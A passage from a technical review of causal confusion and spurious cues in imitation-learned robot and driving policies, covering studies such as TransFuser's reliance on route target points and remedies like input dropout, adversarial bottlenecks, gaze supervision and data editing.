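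They then moved the object 10–15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 rollouts with injection, the arm went to the recorded position. The gripper closed on nothing, or picked up the wrong block if one was there. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned movements tied to positions in the workspace, and that this explains why moving the objects causes so many failures on benchmarks such as LIBERO-PRO.

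The 50 rollouts are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Grant and colleagues overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, after which almost no computation remains. In simulation, they also found that the policy's action exactly matches the recorded one if both are generated from the same random noise. They reused the recorded noise on the real arm, so the arm was in effect replaying recorded commands and would have gone to the old position whatever the policy had learned. Without injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new place.

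The experiment does show that π0.5's last layers contain a specific movement to a fixed destination. The same would be true of a sound policy, since it has to turn "go to the object" into a movement at some point. Injecting at an earlier layer of the action expert would be more informative, because π0.5's later layers can still use the live image. A developer could record the policy's activations as it reaches for an object, move the object, and inject the recording at one layer at a time. If the arm goes to the new position, the destination was not yet fixed at that layer.

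### Changing the instruction

Grant and colleagues also left the scene alone and changed the instruction. With no instruction at all, success fell furthest in the Goal group, where the scene doesn't identify the task, as it had for policies trained without instructions:

| LIBERO group | π0.5, correct instruction | π0.5, none | OpenVLA-OFT, correct instruction | OpenVLA-OFT, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
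| Object | 91.0% | 31.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Spatial | 91.0% | 55.0% | 92.0% | 58.0% |
| Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% | 98.0% | 12.0% |

Emptying the instruction barely affected OpenVLA-OFT's performance in the Object group. π0.5's performance fell much more, and SmolVLA's dropped from 89.2% to zero, perhaps because an empty instruction is unfamiliar. When the team told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Changing the object's name had no statistically detectable effect on where π0.5's arm ended up.

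Internal edits show where the instruction has its effect. When the team replaced the instruction with filler words, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 attempts. Adding a single direction, calculated from the true instruction, to one early layer of the backbone raised this to 113. A random direction of the same strength gave 6, and the true instruction gave 139. This is better evidence about how π0.5 normally works than replacing its last layers, because the rest of the network still had to find the objects and plan the movement.

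### Locating the fault

Grant and colleagues use their injection results to propose some rules for models with a separate action expert. A robot that moves confidently to the wrong place probably has a fault in the action expert, while one that stalls probably has a fault in the backbone. They also suggest looking for clusters of failures. On one long task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting states in one range but succeeded from 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the neighboring ranges, which suggests that a particular layout of objects caused the failures.

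These rules are useful leads, but researchers still disagree about whether the network fails to detect a moved object or detects it without acting on it. Grant and colleagues cite another team that saw π0.5 fail in the same way on real robots and blamed changes in its vision during fine-tuning. Grant's team disagrees because its probes could still decode the relevant information with over 99% accuracy. But those probes identified the type of instruction, not the position of an object. A developer could train a probe on scenes with the basket in many places, then run it while the policy fails. If the probe decodes the basket's new position correctly while the arm reaches for the old one, the network has encoded the move, and the fault lies in how it turns that information into action.

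## Case study of driving policies that steer toward route points

By 2022, the best policies cloned from recorded driving completed most of each test route in the CARLA simulator, and researchers did not fully understand why. The routes were about 1.5 km long, and the training data contained no examples of recovering from a steering error. Small errors should have built up until the cars left the road, but the cars drifted and then came back. The same policies sometimes cut across a turn into the oncoming lane.

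In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) traced both behaviors to the target points, the map coordinates that mark a policy's route. In these tests, the points lay in the center of the lane, about 30 m apart on average. The policies received the next point as an input and had learned to steer toward it.

### Where aiming at the point goes wrong

Suppose a car has drifted 1 m from the center of a straight lane, and the next target point is 10 m ahead. Driving straight at the point brings the car back to the center. A new point appears every 30 m or so, so steering errors have little time to accumulate. Now suppose the car is 20 m before a right-angle turn and the point is 20 m beyond it. If the car drove straight at the point, it would be 10 m from its route at the halfway mark, which is several lane widths.

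The route is a proper reason for the expert's steering, so a target point isn't spurious in the way a brake light is. Only the point's exact position along the route is spurious. Moving the point 15 m further along the same road wouldn't change the expert's steering, but a policy that aims at the point could turn too early or too late. Training on the recordings does little to correct this because the expert's path always passes through the points.

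### Replacing the points with commands

To measure how much the points mattered, Jaeger and colleagues retrained TransFuser, a policy that combines camera and laser scanner data. One version received target points, while the others received only a command, such as to follow the lane or turn right at the next intersection, which doesn't reveal where the lane is. The team trained each version three times and tested it in two towns absent from the training data.

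| Route information | Driving score | Route completed | Route deviations per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target points | 39 ± 9 | 84% ± 7 | 0.00 |
| Commands | 32 ± 8 | 56% ± 12 | 0.86 |
| Commands, with shifted views in training | 35 ± 3 | 54% ± 4 | 0.99 |

The ± figures are standard deviations between training runs. A route deviation means the car took a wrong turn or strayed more than 30 m from its lane. Replacing points with commands cut route completion from 84% to 56% and introduced almost one deviation per kilometer. The difference in driving score is small enough to be due to chance.

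The shifted views were meant to teach recovery directly. During data collection, a second camera, shifted up to 1 m to either side and rotated up to 5°, recorded the road, and the team adjusted the expert's path to match. A policy trained on these views learns to steer back from errors of that size. But the views did not raise route completion for the policy with commands, so they could not replace the target points.

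The team repeated the comparison on AIM, a simpler policy with no laser scanner. Route completion was 86% with target points and 50% with commands, but the driving scores were nearly equal, at 26 and 27. A car that gets further has more opportunities to break rules, which may explain why the extra distance did not improve the score.

These results also cast doubt on earlier explanations of progress in CARLA. *NEAT* (2021) had reported a major improvement in driving from a different form of route information. Route completion for another policy, LAV, rose by about 50 points after it gained a stage that refines the planned path. Jaeger and colleagues note that LAV received the target point only in that stage, so the target point probably accounted for much of the gain.

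### Forcing the car out of its lane

The comparison with commands shows that the policies needed the lane's location, but it doesn't show how they used it. To find out, Jaeger and colleagues forcibly steered cars out of their lanes and looked at the paths the policies planned next. Both TransFuser and LAV planned paths toward the nearest target point, although the training data contained nothing like these situations. When the researchers put the car on a sidewalk in another test, TransFuser with target points drove back to the lane, while the version with commands got stuck.

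Steering toward target points also explained the dangerous turns. At night in a town absent from the training data, TransFuser and another policy, TCP, planned paths that veered toward a target point beyond a bend and into the oncoming lane. These are selected scenes, so they show that the policies do this, but not how often it causes a crash.

The team's final policy steered toward the same side as the target point 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the expert. The policy's high rate is not evidence of a shortcut, because anyone who follows a route will usually steer toward the side where the route goes.

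### A repair that preserved spatial detail

TransFuser also produces a map of the road as a by-product of training. In scenes where its planned path left the road, this map was still quite accurate, so the network had detected the road and the error arose somewhere between detecting it and planning the path.

Jaeger and colleagues suspected that a step called global average pooling led TransFuser to rely on the target point. TransFuser represents its surroundings as an eight-by-eight grid of cells, each holding a list of features, and the pooling step averages the 64 lists into one. If one feature represents a curb, the average preserves roughly how much curb there is but makes its location hard to recover. The target point is still given as precise coordinates, so it is easier to steer by.

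The team replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, which keeps the 64 cells separate, labels each with its position, and lets the planner use the relevant ones. They then added the shifted camera views. They also tested the same sequence of changes on Longest6, a benchmark that uses the training towns.

| Version of TransFuser | Driving score, new towns | Collisions with fixed objects per km, new towns | Driving score, training towns |
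|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged features | 39 ± 9 | 1.04 | 40 ± 3 |
| Transformer decoder | 43 ± 6 | 0.55 | 57 ± 3 |
| Transformer decoder and shifted views | 49 ± 8 | 0.10 | 66 ± 4 |

In the new towns, the driving score rose from 39 to 43 to 49, but with three training runs per version and spreads of 6 to 9 points, these gains could be chance. The collision figures measure the fault more directly, because fixed objects such as poles stand outside the lanes in CARLA, and a policy that hits fewer of them is leaving its lane less often. The gains in the training towns are also too large to be variation between runs.

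The new decoder stayed on the road in several scenes where the old one had cut the turn. But neither collisions nor driving score measures how strongly a path depends on the target point. Better use of the scene could improve both even if the policy still relied heavily on that point. When the team fed the target point into the new decoder alongside the grid cells, it received 25% of the attention, 16.5 times what an even split would give it. This suggests the point still mattered, though attention weights are weak evidence of what a network uses.

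### Averaging over possible future speeds

Jaeger and colleagues found that another puzzling behavior, slowing down at green lights, was unrelated to target points. TransFuser plans by predicting waypoints, the car's positions at fixed time intervals, and the spacing between them sets the speed. The expert program always aimed for 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h, but TransFuser's predicted speeds covered the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h.

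Their explanation is that TransFuser has to commit to one set of waypoints even when the future is uncertain. A green light may turn red, or a cyclist may cut in. The policy then predicts something between driving on and stopping. (Some intermediate speeds would occur anyway, since waypoints record a car's actual positions, and a car that accelerates from 0 to 29 km/h passes through every speed in between.)

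The team separated steering from speed to test whether this averaging helped. The new version predicted a path as points at fixed distances and gave a probability for each of the four speeds. If it assigns 60% to 29 km/h and 40% to stopping, choosing the likelier speed gives 29 km/h, while the weighted average is 17.4 km/h.

| How the policy sets its speed | Driving score | Collisions with vehicles per km |
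|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 49 ± 8 | 0.70 |
| Most likely speed | 40 ± 1 | 1.25 |
| Weighted average of speeds | 50 ± 3 | 0.83 |

Always choosing the most likely speed led to many more collisions, and averaging the speeds removed most of that increase. Averaging "go" and "stop" makes the car slow down while it is unsure, whereas averaging two ways around an obstacle steers the car into it. Predicting a separate probability for each speed also makes diagnosis easier. If a car slows at a green light, a developer can check whether the policy was undecided or confidently predicted a low speed. A confident prediction would be a better reason to suspect a spurious cue.

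### Experts who see more than the policy

The repaired policy, TransFuser++, became a standard starting point for later work. In *LEAD* (2025, revised 2026), Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, who included all three of the 2023 paper's authors, found that it still relied too heavily on target points. They changed the demonstrations before working on that fault.

TransFuser++ was trained to imitate PDM-Lite, the same rule-based expert used to train PlanT 2.0. PDM-Lite reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator, including those that the policy's sensors can't detect. It may therefore brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van when the policy's sensors detect only the van and provide no apparent reason to brake.

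Such demonstrations can create spurious cues in two ways. First, the policy may learn to respond to whatever was visible when the expert acted. For example, if a simulator hides pedestrians only behind white vans, the policy learns to brake for white vans. The scenario is a hidden confounder because it determines both the van the policy sees and the pedestrian the expert brakes for. Gerstenecker and colleagues saw PlanT 2.0 slow down in a similar way for a particular layout of parked cars.

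The expert's early braking also makes the visible pedestrian a less useful input for the policy. The expert's car is already slow when the pedestrian steps out, so the recordings contain few examples of a pedestrian appearing in front of a fast car. The car's falling speed may also predict further braking as well as the pedestrian does. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes a crash of this kind at night, in which TransFuser++ approached a pedestrian who was barely visible until the headlights reached them. The expert would have braked earlier, so the policy had probably never learned to brake in that situation.

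Zimmerlin and colleagues adjusted the expert, PDM-Lite, so that it braked later and more sharply, when the pedestrian was easier to see. Policies trained on the new demonstrations hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, while the expert's pedestrian collision rate did not change.

Nguyen and colleagues restricted the expert more broadly. Their expert, also called LEAD, ignores road users and traffic lights outside the policy's camera view. It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, brakes for nearby visible hazards even if it predicts no collision, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when turning across traffic. With the same policy design and amount of data, the driving score on Longest6 v2, an updated version of the benchmark, rose from 22.51 to 34.05. LEAD and PDM-Lite both score 73 on this benchmark, so the gain came from demonstrations that were easier to learn from, not from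 a better driver. The experiment changed the expert's view and caution together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Route information that came too late

Two kinds of failure stood out once the policy was trained on better demonstrations. When a target point was far away or in an odd position, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path became disjointed and unusable. When the point lay in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the car steered hard toward it and ignored other traffic. These failures occurred even in clear weather and light traffic, where neither poor visibility nor confusing demonstrations could explain them.

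TransFuser++ already had the decoder that was supposed to fix the shortcut, so weak scene features were no longer enough to explain it. Nguyen and colleagues proposed two other explanations, the first being that the target point entered the network too late. After the transformer decoder, TransFuser++ passed its plan through a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that produces the path one point at a time, and the target point set the GRU's starting state. The decoder had six layers and used 256 numbers to represent each part of the plan, while the GRU had one layer and used 64. The route and the scene were therefore combined only in this smaller final stage, where the target point was the stronger signal.

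The 2023 repair had left the GRU in place, and the GRU affected only the steering. The policy predicted speed without using the target point, so a car that had left its route could turn sharply toward the point at the wrong speed for the turn.

Their other explanation was that a single point gives too little information about the route. For instance, it may not show that the car must change lanes before an exit. Steering straight toward the point is then a convenient guess.

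The team tested these explanations by removing the GRU and feeding the target point into the decoder alongside the scene features. They then replaced the single point with the previous, current and next points, and switched to each new point earlier. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above it.

| Change | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ with the original expert | 22.51 ± 4.42 | 83.56 ± 0.32 |
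| Restricted expert | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
| No GRU, target point enters earlier | 40.70 ± 2.86 | 87.26 ± 0.47 |
| Three target points, earlier switching | 42.13 ± 0.75 | 89.29 ± 0.45 |

The evidence for the late-entry explanation is fairly strong. Removing the GRU raised the Longest6 v2 score by more than 6 points, well beyond the variation between three training runs, and made the disjointed paths much rarer. But the change also removed a bottleneck and rescaled the target point's coordinates, so the result doesn't completely isolate the effect of timing.

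Supplying more target points raised the score by about 2 on Bench2Drive, which is large compared with the spread, and by 1.43 on Longest6 v2, which could be chance. Zimmerlin and colleagues had earlier given TransFuser++ two target points instead of one, and its driving score on a set of short routes fell from 85 to 82. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that extra points help only if they enter the network in the right place. That would explain why the two results differ, but Nguyen and colleagues added the extra points only after removing the GRU, so their comparison doesn't test this explanation directly.

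Moving the target point while keeping the scene the same tests the shortcut more directly. The *LEAD* project page shows the paths that two policies planned for several positions of the point, including some that can't be reached by road. The policy with late route information followed the points off the road, while the one with early route information stayed on the road and ignored the unreachable points. This is only one illustrated scene, but it shows directly whether a policy steers toward the point, which a driving score can't do. A similar test of TransFuser++ in 2023 might have shown that the repair was incomplete.

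Jaeger and colleagues were right that the fault lay in how the network turned scene features into a path, and their new decoder greatly reduced collisions with fixed objects. But their account of the fault was incomplete, since a network with the new decoder could still rely too heavily on the route point. A better score after a repair is evidence that the repair helped, but it doesn't establish that the diagnosis was complete.

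### The cost of losing the shortcut

Each of Nguyen's changes made most kinds of infraction less frequent, but route deviations increased. The older policy steered back to the nearest target point whenever it left its route. The new one relied on the points less, and it had no other way to recover, because its demonstrations still showed only cars on their route.

The final policy, TransFuser v6, also used more data and more sensors. In a town withheld from training, it completed 39.7% of each route on average, compared with 50.2% for TransFuser++. It committed fewer infractions and had a higher length-adjusted driving score (4.04 against 2.12). The shorter distance is consistent with the loss of the shortcut, but too much else changed between the two policies to attribute it to that.

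On Longest6 v2, the final policy reached 62, much closer to the expert's 73. According to the project's code release, kesai-labs' *LEAD* (2025), reproducing the published results requires three hand-written aids, including one for stop signs and one that makes the car creep forward. The developers expect similar performance without them.

The shortcut therefore made cars cut corners but also brought lost cars back to the route. Before removing a cue, a developer can check for such benefits by forcing the policy into trouble and observing whether the cue helps it recover. If it does, the policy will need another way to recover, such as training on situations away from the route. Nguyen and colleagues suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning for this.

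The benefit also depends on an accurate map. Jaeger and colleagues warn that CARLA's target points mark the lane center precisely, but points on real roads may not. If a real map were off by half a lane, a policy that corrected its steering at every point would repeatedly drive to the wrong place.

### Later results on route information

Studies using recorded real-world driving have found the opposite fault. In *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave TransFuser random or wrong navigation commands on the NAVSIM benchmark, and its score hardly changed. Removing the commands slightly improved the score. The policy evidently planned from the scene and ignored the route.

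Hua and colleagues attribute this partly to poor labels. A car that continues ahead through a roundabout moves sideways enough to be labeled "turn left", and one that changes lanes early for a distant turn is labeled "go forward". A policy trained on commands that often contradict the expert's path learns to disregard them. The benchmark may also contribute, because it scores only four seconds of driving, and in many scenes a car has few reasonable paths in that time. When the team gave TransFuser a denser description of the route, its score rose from 84.0 to 85.5. The description included a line along the center of the road ahead, with noise added so that the policy couldn't rely on the line's exact position.

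*CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the route from the response to traffic during training. One part of the policy learns how the car would drive with no other road users, or do(other road users = none). Another learns how the expert departed from that path because of traffic. The policy scored 91.2 on NAVSIM, but the team did not test whether it follows its route too closely.

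In October 2026, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that steering toward target points can also come from outside the policy. Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrides the policy's steering and steers toward the target point. When they prevented this on ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed. A program with no sensors, driving toward each target point at constant speed, scored 48.57, close to both policies under the default controller. A developer who sees a car steer toward target points on this benchmark therefore needs to compare the policy's planned path with the steering the controller applied before looking for a fault in the network.

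## Choosing a correction that fits the diagnosis

The right correction depends on whether the policy has a legitimate use for the cue, and on whether the training data would teach it to act on something else. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't just delete the target point from their policy's inputs, because a car needs to know its route. Deleting the brake light would be an easy repair, because a car doesn't need to see its own.

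### When the policy never needs the cue

The simplest correction is to remove the input, or cover it in the image, and retrain, which takes one training run. This fails if another input carries the same information, as when the policy can still estimate speed from video after the speedometer reading is removed, or if the policy needed the input. Codevilla and colleagues gave their driving policy its speed because a single image doesn't show whether the car should accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed.

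Guo and colleagues removed an input from a residual head, a small network that corrects a robot's existing policy. That policy, a large base model, stays frozen. An operator watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong, and the head learns from these takeovers what correction to add to the base model's action. If the base model proposes a_b and the operator does a_h, the head's training target is Δ* = a_h − a_b.

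It seems natural to give the head a_b as an input, along with the camera images and joint readings. Guo and colleagues prove a theorem about this design. If the head can be any function of its inputs, training it to predict the correction is equivalent to training a new policy f to predict the operator's whole action from the same inputs. The two problems have the same lowest loss, and a head Δ is optimal exactly when the policy f = a_b + Δ is optimal. The proof has two steps:

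1. The head's error is Δ − (a_h − a_b), which equals (a_b + Δ) − a_h. This is the error of f, so a head and its matching policy always have the same loss.
2. Every head has exactly one matching policy. Adding a_b to Δ gives f, and subtracting it gives Δ back. Both are allowed functions because a_b is among the inputs.

Guo and colleagues conclude that causal confusion is "inevitable" with this design. The head has to learn the operator's full action from a few takeovers, in the situations where a much larger model has failed.

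The theorem doesn't establish that much, because several heads can fit the training data equally well and it doesn't determine which one training will produce. Suppose the base model always aims 2 mm to the left of a socket. In three takeovers it aims for 10, 30 and 50 mm, and the operator moves to 12, 32 and 52 mm. One possible head adds 2 mm to whatever the base model proposes. Another finds the socket in the image and subtracts the base model's proposal. Both have zero training loss, and both correspond to cloned policies, the first to "go 2 mm to the right of the base model's aim" and the second to "go to the socket". When the socket is somewhere new, the first head works immediately, while the second works only if it learned to locate sockets from three examples.

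The socket-finding head fails because it discards the base model's skill and has too little data to replace it. It isn't causally confused in the usual sense either, because it cancels a_b, the supposed cue, completely. An intervention test that changed a_b while keeping the scene the same would not change where the robot goes. The theorem therefore shows that the task reduces to ordinary cloning, which is a problem when data are scarce.

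The proof would apply even to a head that doesn't receive a_b, provided that the base model always gives the same action for the same images and joint readings, because a sufficiently flexible head could then compute a_b from those inputs. Withholding a_b must therefore help for a practical reason, probably that a small head can't easily reproduce a large model's output. The theorem also leaves out the training loss's penalty on large corrections.

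The practical evidence for withholding a_b is better. In the repaired design, the head receives the length of the base model's proposed step but not its direction. On a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base model π0.5 succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Adding the repaired head raised this to 95.0%, but a head that also received a_b lowered it to 40.0%. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target, making small back-and-forth movements until time ran out.

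On a real arm that had to insert three kinds of plug into a power strip, success rose from 10.0% (3 of 30 attempts) to 53.3% (16 of 30) after two hours of operator work. Retraining the base model on the same two hours of work, a method called HG-DAgger, gave a success rate of 20.0%. These results support the method as a whole, but the real-arm tests didn't include a head that received a_b, so only the simulation isolates the effect of withholding a_b.

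A driving system also shows that the confusion is avoidable. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a correction module that helped in dangerous scenes even though it receives the base policy's planned path. They trained it on many simulated rollouts, which gave it far more data than a few takeovers would.

### When the cue is partly useful

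Observation history encourages copying but also contains information about speed, so Wen and colleagues tested ways to keep that information without encouraging copying. They used six simulated robots whose current observations included joint positions but not velocities.

Input dropout is the easiest correction to apply. It hides the suspect input at random during training so that the policy has to learn to act without it, and it needs no new data. However, it doesn't discourage the policy from using the cue whenever it is visible. Singh and Kanjilal's robot policy followed false object positions even though the list of positions was sometimes hidden during training. Wen and colleagues applied dropout to the earlier observations, and the policy did worse than plain cloning from history in five of the six tasks. They point out that dropout was originally tested on a cue contained in a single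 input, whereas in their tasks the last action could be recovered from many inputs together.

One correction trains a second network, an adversary, against the policy. The policy's encoder E turns observations into features e_t, and its decoder F turns those features into an action. The adversary D learns to predict the previous action a_{t−1} from the features, while the encoder learns to make this prediction difficult.

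Removing everything related to the previous action would also remove information the policy needs. In the invented braking data, knowing whether there is a pedestrian reduces the uncertainty about the previous action from 0.72 to 0.23 bits, so training would favor removing the pedestrian from the encoding. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the correct current action a_t. Knowing a_t already reduces the uncertainty to 0.23 bits. Adding the pedestrian reduces it no further, but adding the brake light reduces it to zero, so training now favors removing the light but not the pedestrian.

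The full objective is

min over E, F and max over D of: E[L(F(e_t), a_t)] + λ·KL(p(e_t) ‖ N(0, I)) − α·L(D(μ_t, a_t), a_{t−1}).

The E before the square bracket denotes an average, and L is a prediction error such as squared error. The first term trains the policy to imitate the expert. The middle term is an information bottleneck. The encoder outputs a mean μ_t and a spread, the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution, and the penalty discourages the encoder from passing on more information than necessary. The last term, weighted by α, trains the adversary to recover the previous action and the encoder to prevent this.

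| Average reward | One observation | With history | History with dropout | Adversary and bottleneck | DAgger, 1,000 expert queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 830 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
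| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 | 812 (500,000 queries) | 4,963 |

The adversarial method beat plain cloning in every task without any new data, although it remained far below the expert on Humanoid. The team checked the mechanism directly in Hopper and found that, with the adversary alone, adding the features to the current action did not make the previous action easier to predict.

The adversary also raised the held-out error in Hopper roughly tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948, while the reward rose from 293 to 683. A developer who compared only prediction errors would have rejected the policy that earned more reward.

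The method requires the developer to know the cue and have its value in every recording. It also adds a competing network, which Wen and colleagues found easier to train with separate learning rates and added noise. They describe the improvement on camera images as "not significant yet", so a developer with a camera-based policy should treat the method as experimental.

Codevilla and colleagues used a gentler correction for the inertia problem. Their policy still receives the car's speed, but the network that processes the image must also predict that speed. The image doesn't show the speedometer, so the network has to learn which features of a scene, including clear roads, curves and the state of traffic lights, go with which speeds. These features can lead the policy to move off at a green light even when its speed input is zero.

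| Share of routes completed without a crash | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Training town, empty | 92% | 97% |
| Training town, regular traffic | 72% | 83% |
| Training town, dense traffic | 28% | 42% |
| New town and weather, empty | 66% | 90% |
| New town and weather, regular traffic | 54% | 56% |
| New town and weather, dense traffic | 13% | 24% |

The extra branch needs no additional labeling because every recording already includes the speed. The largest gain came in an empty new town, where there is no moving traffic to prompt a stopped car to set off. But the gain was measured in overall success rate, so part of it may come from generally better image features. The results in dense traffic are also uncertain, since success there could change by 38% between training runs with different seeds. Codevilla and colleagues call the branch "not a final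 solution".

### When the expert can point to the right cue

People tend to look at what they are reacting to, and an eye tracker can record this while they demonstrate a task. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, turn each recording into a mask with bright spots where the expert looked. The mask includes gaze points from earlier and later frames, which are fainter and wider the further away they are in time. Training then minimizes

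L = L_BC + λ · (average squared difference between the policy's activation map and the gaze mask).

L_BC is the ordinary cloning loss. The activation map shows how active the last image-processing layer is at each location, so the added term encourages activity where the expert looked and suppresses it elsewhere, and the finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

On 15 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, this correction raised scores by an average of 27.1% over plain cloning and improved them in 14 games. The paper's headline figure of 179% compares this kind of gain with the gains of other methods. In 11 of the games, though, the corrected policy still scored lower than plain cloning did on the normal screen, so covering the cue is the better option when a developer can do it.

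The benefit in driving was smaller. In CARLA, the method improved on cloning by 8.2% on routes from the demonstrations and 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting, with one trained network per method. Collecting the gaze data is also only a moderate burden, since in the two games where this was tested, the method still worked reasonably well with gaze data for only 20% of the recordings.

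Gaze can't separate a spurious cue from a cause in the same place. When an expert driver watches the car ahead, the same pixels show its brake lights and, over several frames, reveal the expert's own speed. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method doesn't address the copycat problem for policies that infer the last action from history. Their proof that gaze makes a policy robust assumes that the expert never looks at spurious cues and that the policy's features can be recovered completely from the gaze mask. They acknowledge that neither assumption holds in practice.

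*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) asks people to mark the relevant objects instead. Suppose a bowl always stands 10 cm to the left of a cup that the robot must grasp. "Go to the cup" and "go 10 cm to the right of the bowl" fit every demonstration equally well, as does any weighted average of the two. Even a thousand more demonstrations with the same arrangement wouldn't distinguish them. If X is the matrix of inputs and W the true weights, any V with XV = 0 can be added to W without changing any predicted action. This requires an exact linear relationship between inputs, although *CIVIL* attributes it to any correlation. If the bowl is elsewhere in a few demonstrations, the true weights fit best, but a network may still learn the wrong ones.

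The teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and names objects aloud while demonstrating. Training then has two phases:

1. A program blacks out everything in the images except the marked or named objects. The policy learns from these masked images, and some of its features must match the markers' positions.
2. A second network learns to produce the same features from the full images, so the robot can later work without markers or masks.

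In one study, ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot to place a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about 11 demonstrations each without markers and speech and about 9 with them. The researchers then trained each method on seven minutes of the pooled data. The policy trained with markers and speech succeeded in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for plain cloning. Eight of the ten participants had used robots before, so complete beginners might find the marking harder.

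The second phase uses full images, in which the bowl still reveals where the cup is, so the second network could learn to locate the cup from the bowl. Dai and colleagues reduce this risk by adding recordings of rearranged scenes without any demonstrated actions. In two of their three simulated tasks, they collected as many of these recordings as demonstrations, so some of the method's advantage there may come from the extra variety rather than the marking.

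### When the data tie the cue to the action

If two cues always occur together, the most direct correction is to record them apart. The *CUPID* bookshelf data, for instance, lacked single books against a dark background. Adding 40 such demonstrations and 40 more with a stacked book against white would make the direction of the pull independent of the background. Deleting demonstrations, as *CUPID* did, can balance those with a white background but can't supply the missing combination. New recordings need not cover every combination, since Xing and colleagues broke a shortcut by filming one extra object from both viewpoints.

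Editing the images can take less work than recording new ones. In the braking example, a developer could paint the light on or off at random in all 1,000 frames and keep the expert's actions. The expert would then brake in about 20% of frames whether the light was on or off, so the light would no longer predict braking. This works only for cues that the developer can change without changing the right action. Randomizing the speed reading, for example, would contradict the video and sometimes make the recorded action wrong.

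Tong and colleagues automated such edits for robots with several cameras. An image model changes the background or lighting in the first frame, and a video model then generates a matching version of the whole demonstration from every camera. Outlines from the original video preserve the movements. The team chose how much generated data to mix in, then tested the policies on a real robot with 20 trials per condition.

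| Policy and task | Usual scene, before → after | New background, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| π0, picking up a toy | 40% → 70% | 5% → 85% |
| π0, folding clothes | 60% → 80% | 10% → 85% |
| Diffusion policy, picking up a toy | 55% → 70% | 0% → 85% |

The gains with new backgrounds are far too large to be due to chance. Prediction error was again a poor guide to how well the robot performed. In the clothes-folding task, the error on ordinary scenes rose from 0.0021 to 0.0036 when the team added an equal amount of generated data to the real data, yet the robot folded more successfully in its usual surroundings.

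More generated data isn't always better. On scenes with changed visuals, the error fell from 0.0700 without generated data to 0.0010 with equal amounts of generated and real data, but rose to 0.0242 with three times as much generated as real data. Tong and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that training becomes unstable beyond a threshold. But the error fell again to 0.0015 at four times as much, so the rise may reflect one bad training run. Tong and colleagues also warn that flaws in the generated videos can become new spurious cues. Training π0 took about 50 hours on eight high-end graphics processors for each mixture, so trying many mixtures takes a lot of computing time.

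### When the policy meets states the expert never showed

Editing the recordings can't teach a policy to recover from a situation they don't contain. The developer needs new situations and a way to decide what the policy should have done in them.

An expert can supply the correct actions, as in DAgger. In Wen's experiments, 100 expert queries gave results broadly similar to the adversarial method, and 1,000 gave clearly better ones on Walker2d and Reacher. The expert must be able to say what to do in states the policy has reached, which is easy for a program but awkward for a person who isn't holding the controls. Operator takeovers avoid this difficulty because the operator drives the robot out of trouble, but someone has to watch the robot, and it has to fail safely.

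A simulator can supply the new situations without an operator. Lin and colleagues rebuilt recorded streets from the nuScenes dataset as three-dimensional scenes in which a car can leave its original path. They altered the plans of existing driving policies by rotating them, shortening them and adding noise, then simulated the results and scored them for progress, lane position, collisions and speed. They used this data to train one module that proposes corrections to the base policy's plan and another that predicts each proposal's long-term score, so that the system can pick the best of 20.

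The closed-loop score of the planner UniAD rose from 22.2 to 60.9 out of 100 on 70 unfamiliar scenes, and from 4.5 to 70.4 on ten scenes in which another vehicle behaved dangerously. Simulated data alone helped much less. A policy that cloned the safe parts of the same data scored 34.6 and 13.5, although it also used a different network. In the unfamiliar scenes, UniAD scored 60.9 with or without the correction module, so the gain there came from choosing between plans by their predicted consequences. The correction module helped mainly in the dangerous scenes, where it raised route completion by about 20%.

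This approach needs a realistic simulator and a score that captures good driving. When Lin and colleagues left route progress out of the score, the result in unfamiliar scenes fell to 5.1. The rebuilt images are reliable only near the recorded path, so the team discarded simulated drives that strayed too far, which means the policy still gets no practice in those situations. The team also tested the policy in the same simulator they used to train it.

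Reinforcement learning goes further by letting the policy improve through trial and error in closed loop. It can discover recoveries that no expert demonstrated, but it needs a reward and many attempts. In Guo's socket task, a method called HIL-SERL received two hours of demonstrations and a reward only for success. After exploring on the real robot, it inserted the plug in only 3.3% of tests.

### From diagnosis to first remedy

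| Diagnosis | First remedy | Sign that the remedy was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The policy follows a cue it never needs | Remove or cover the cue and retrain | The same failure returns through another input, or the policy loses an ability it had |
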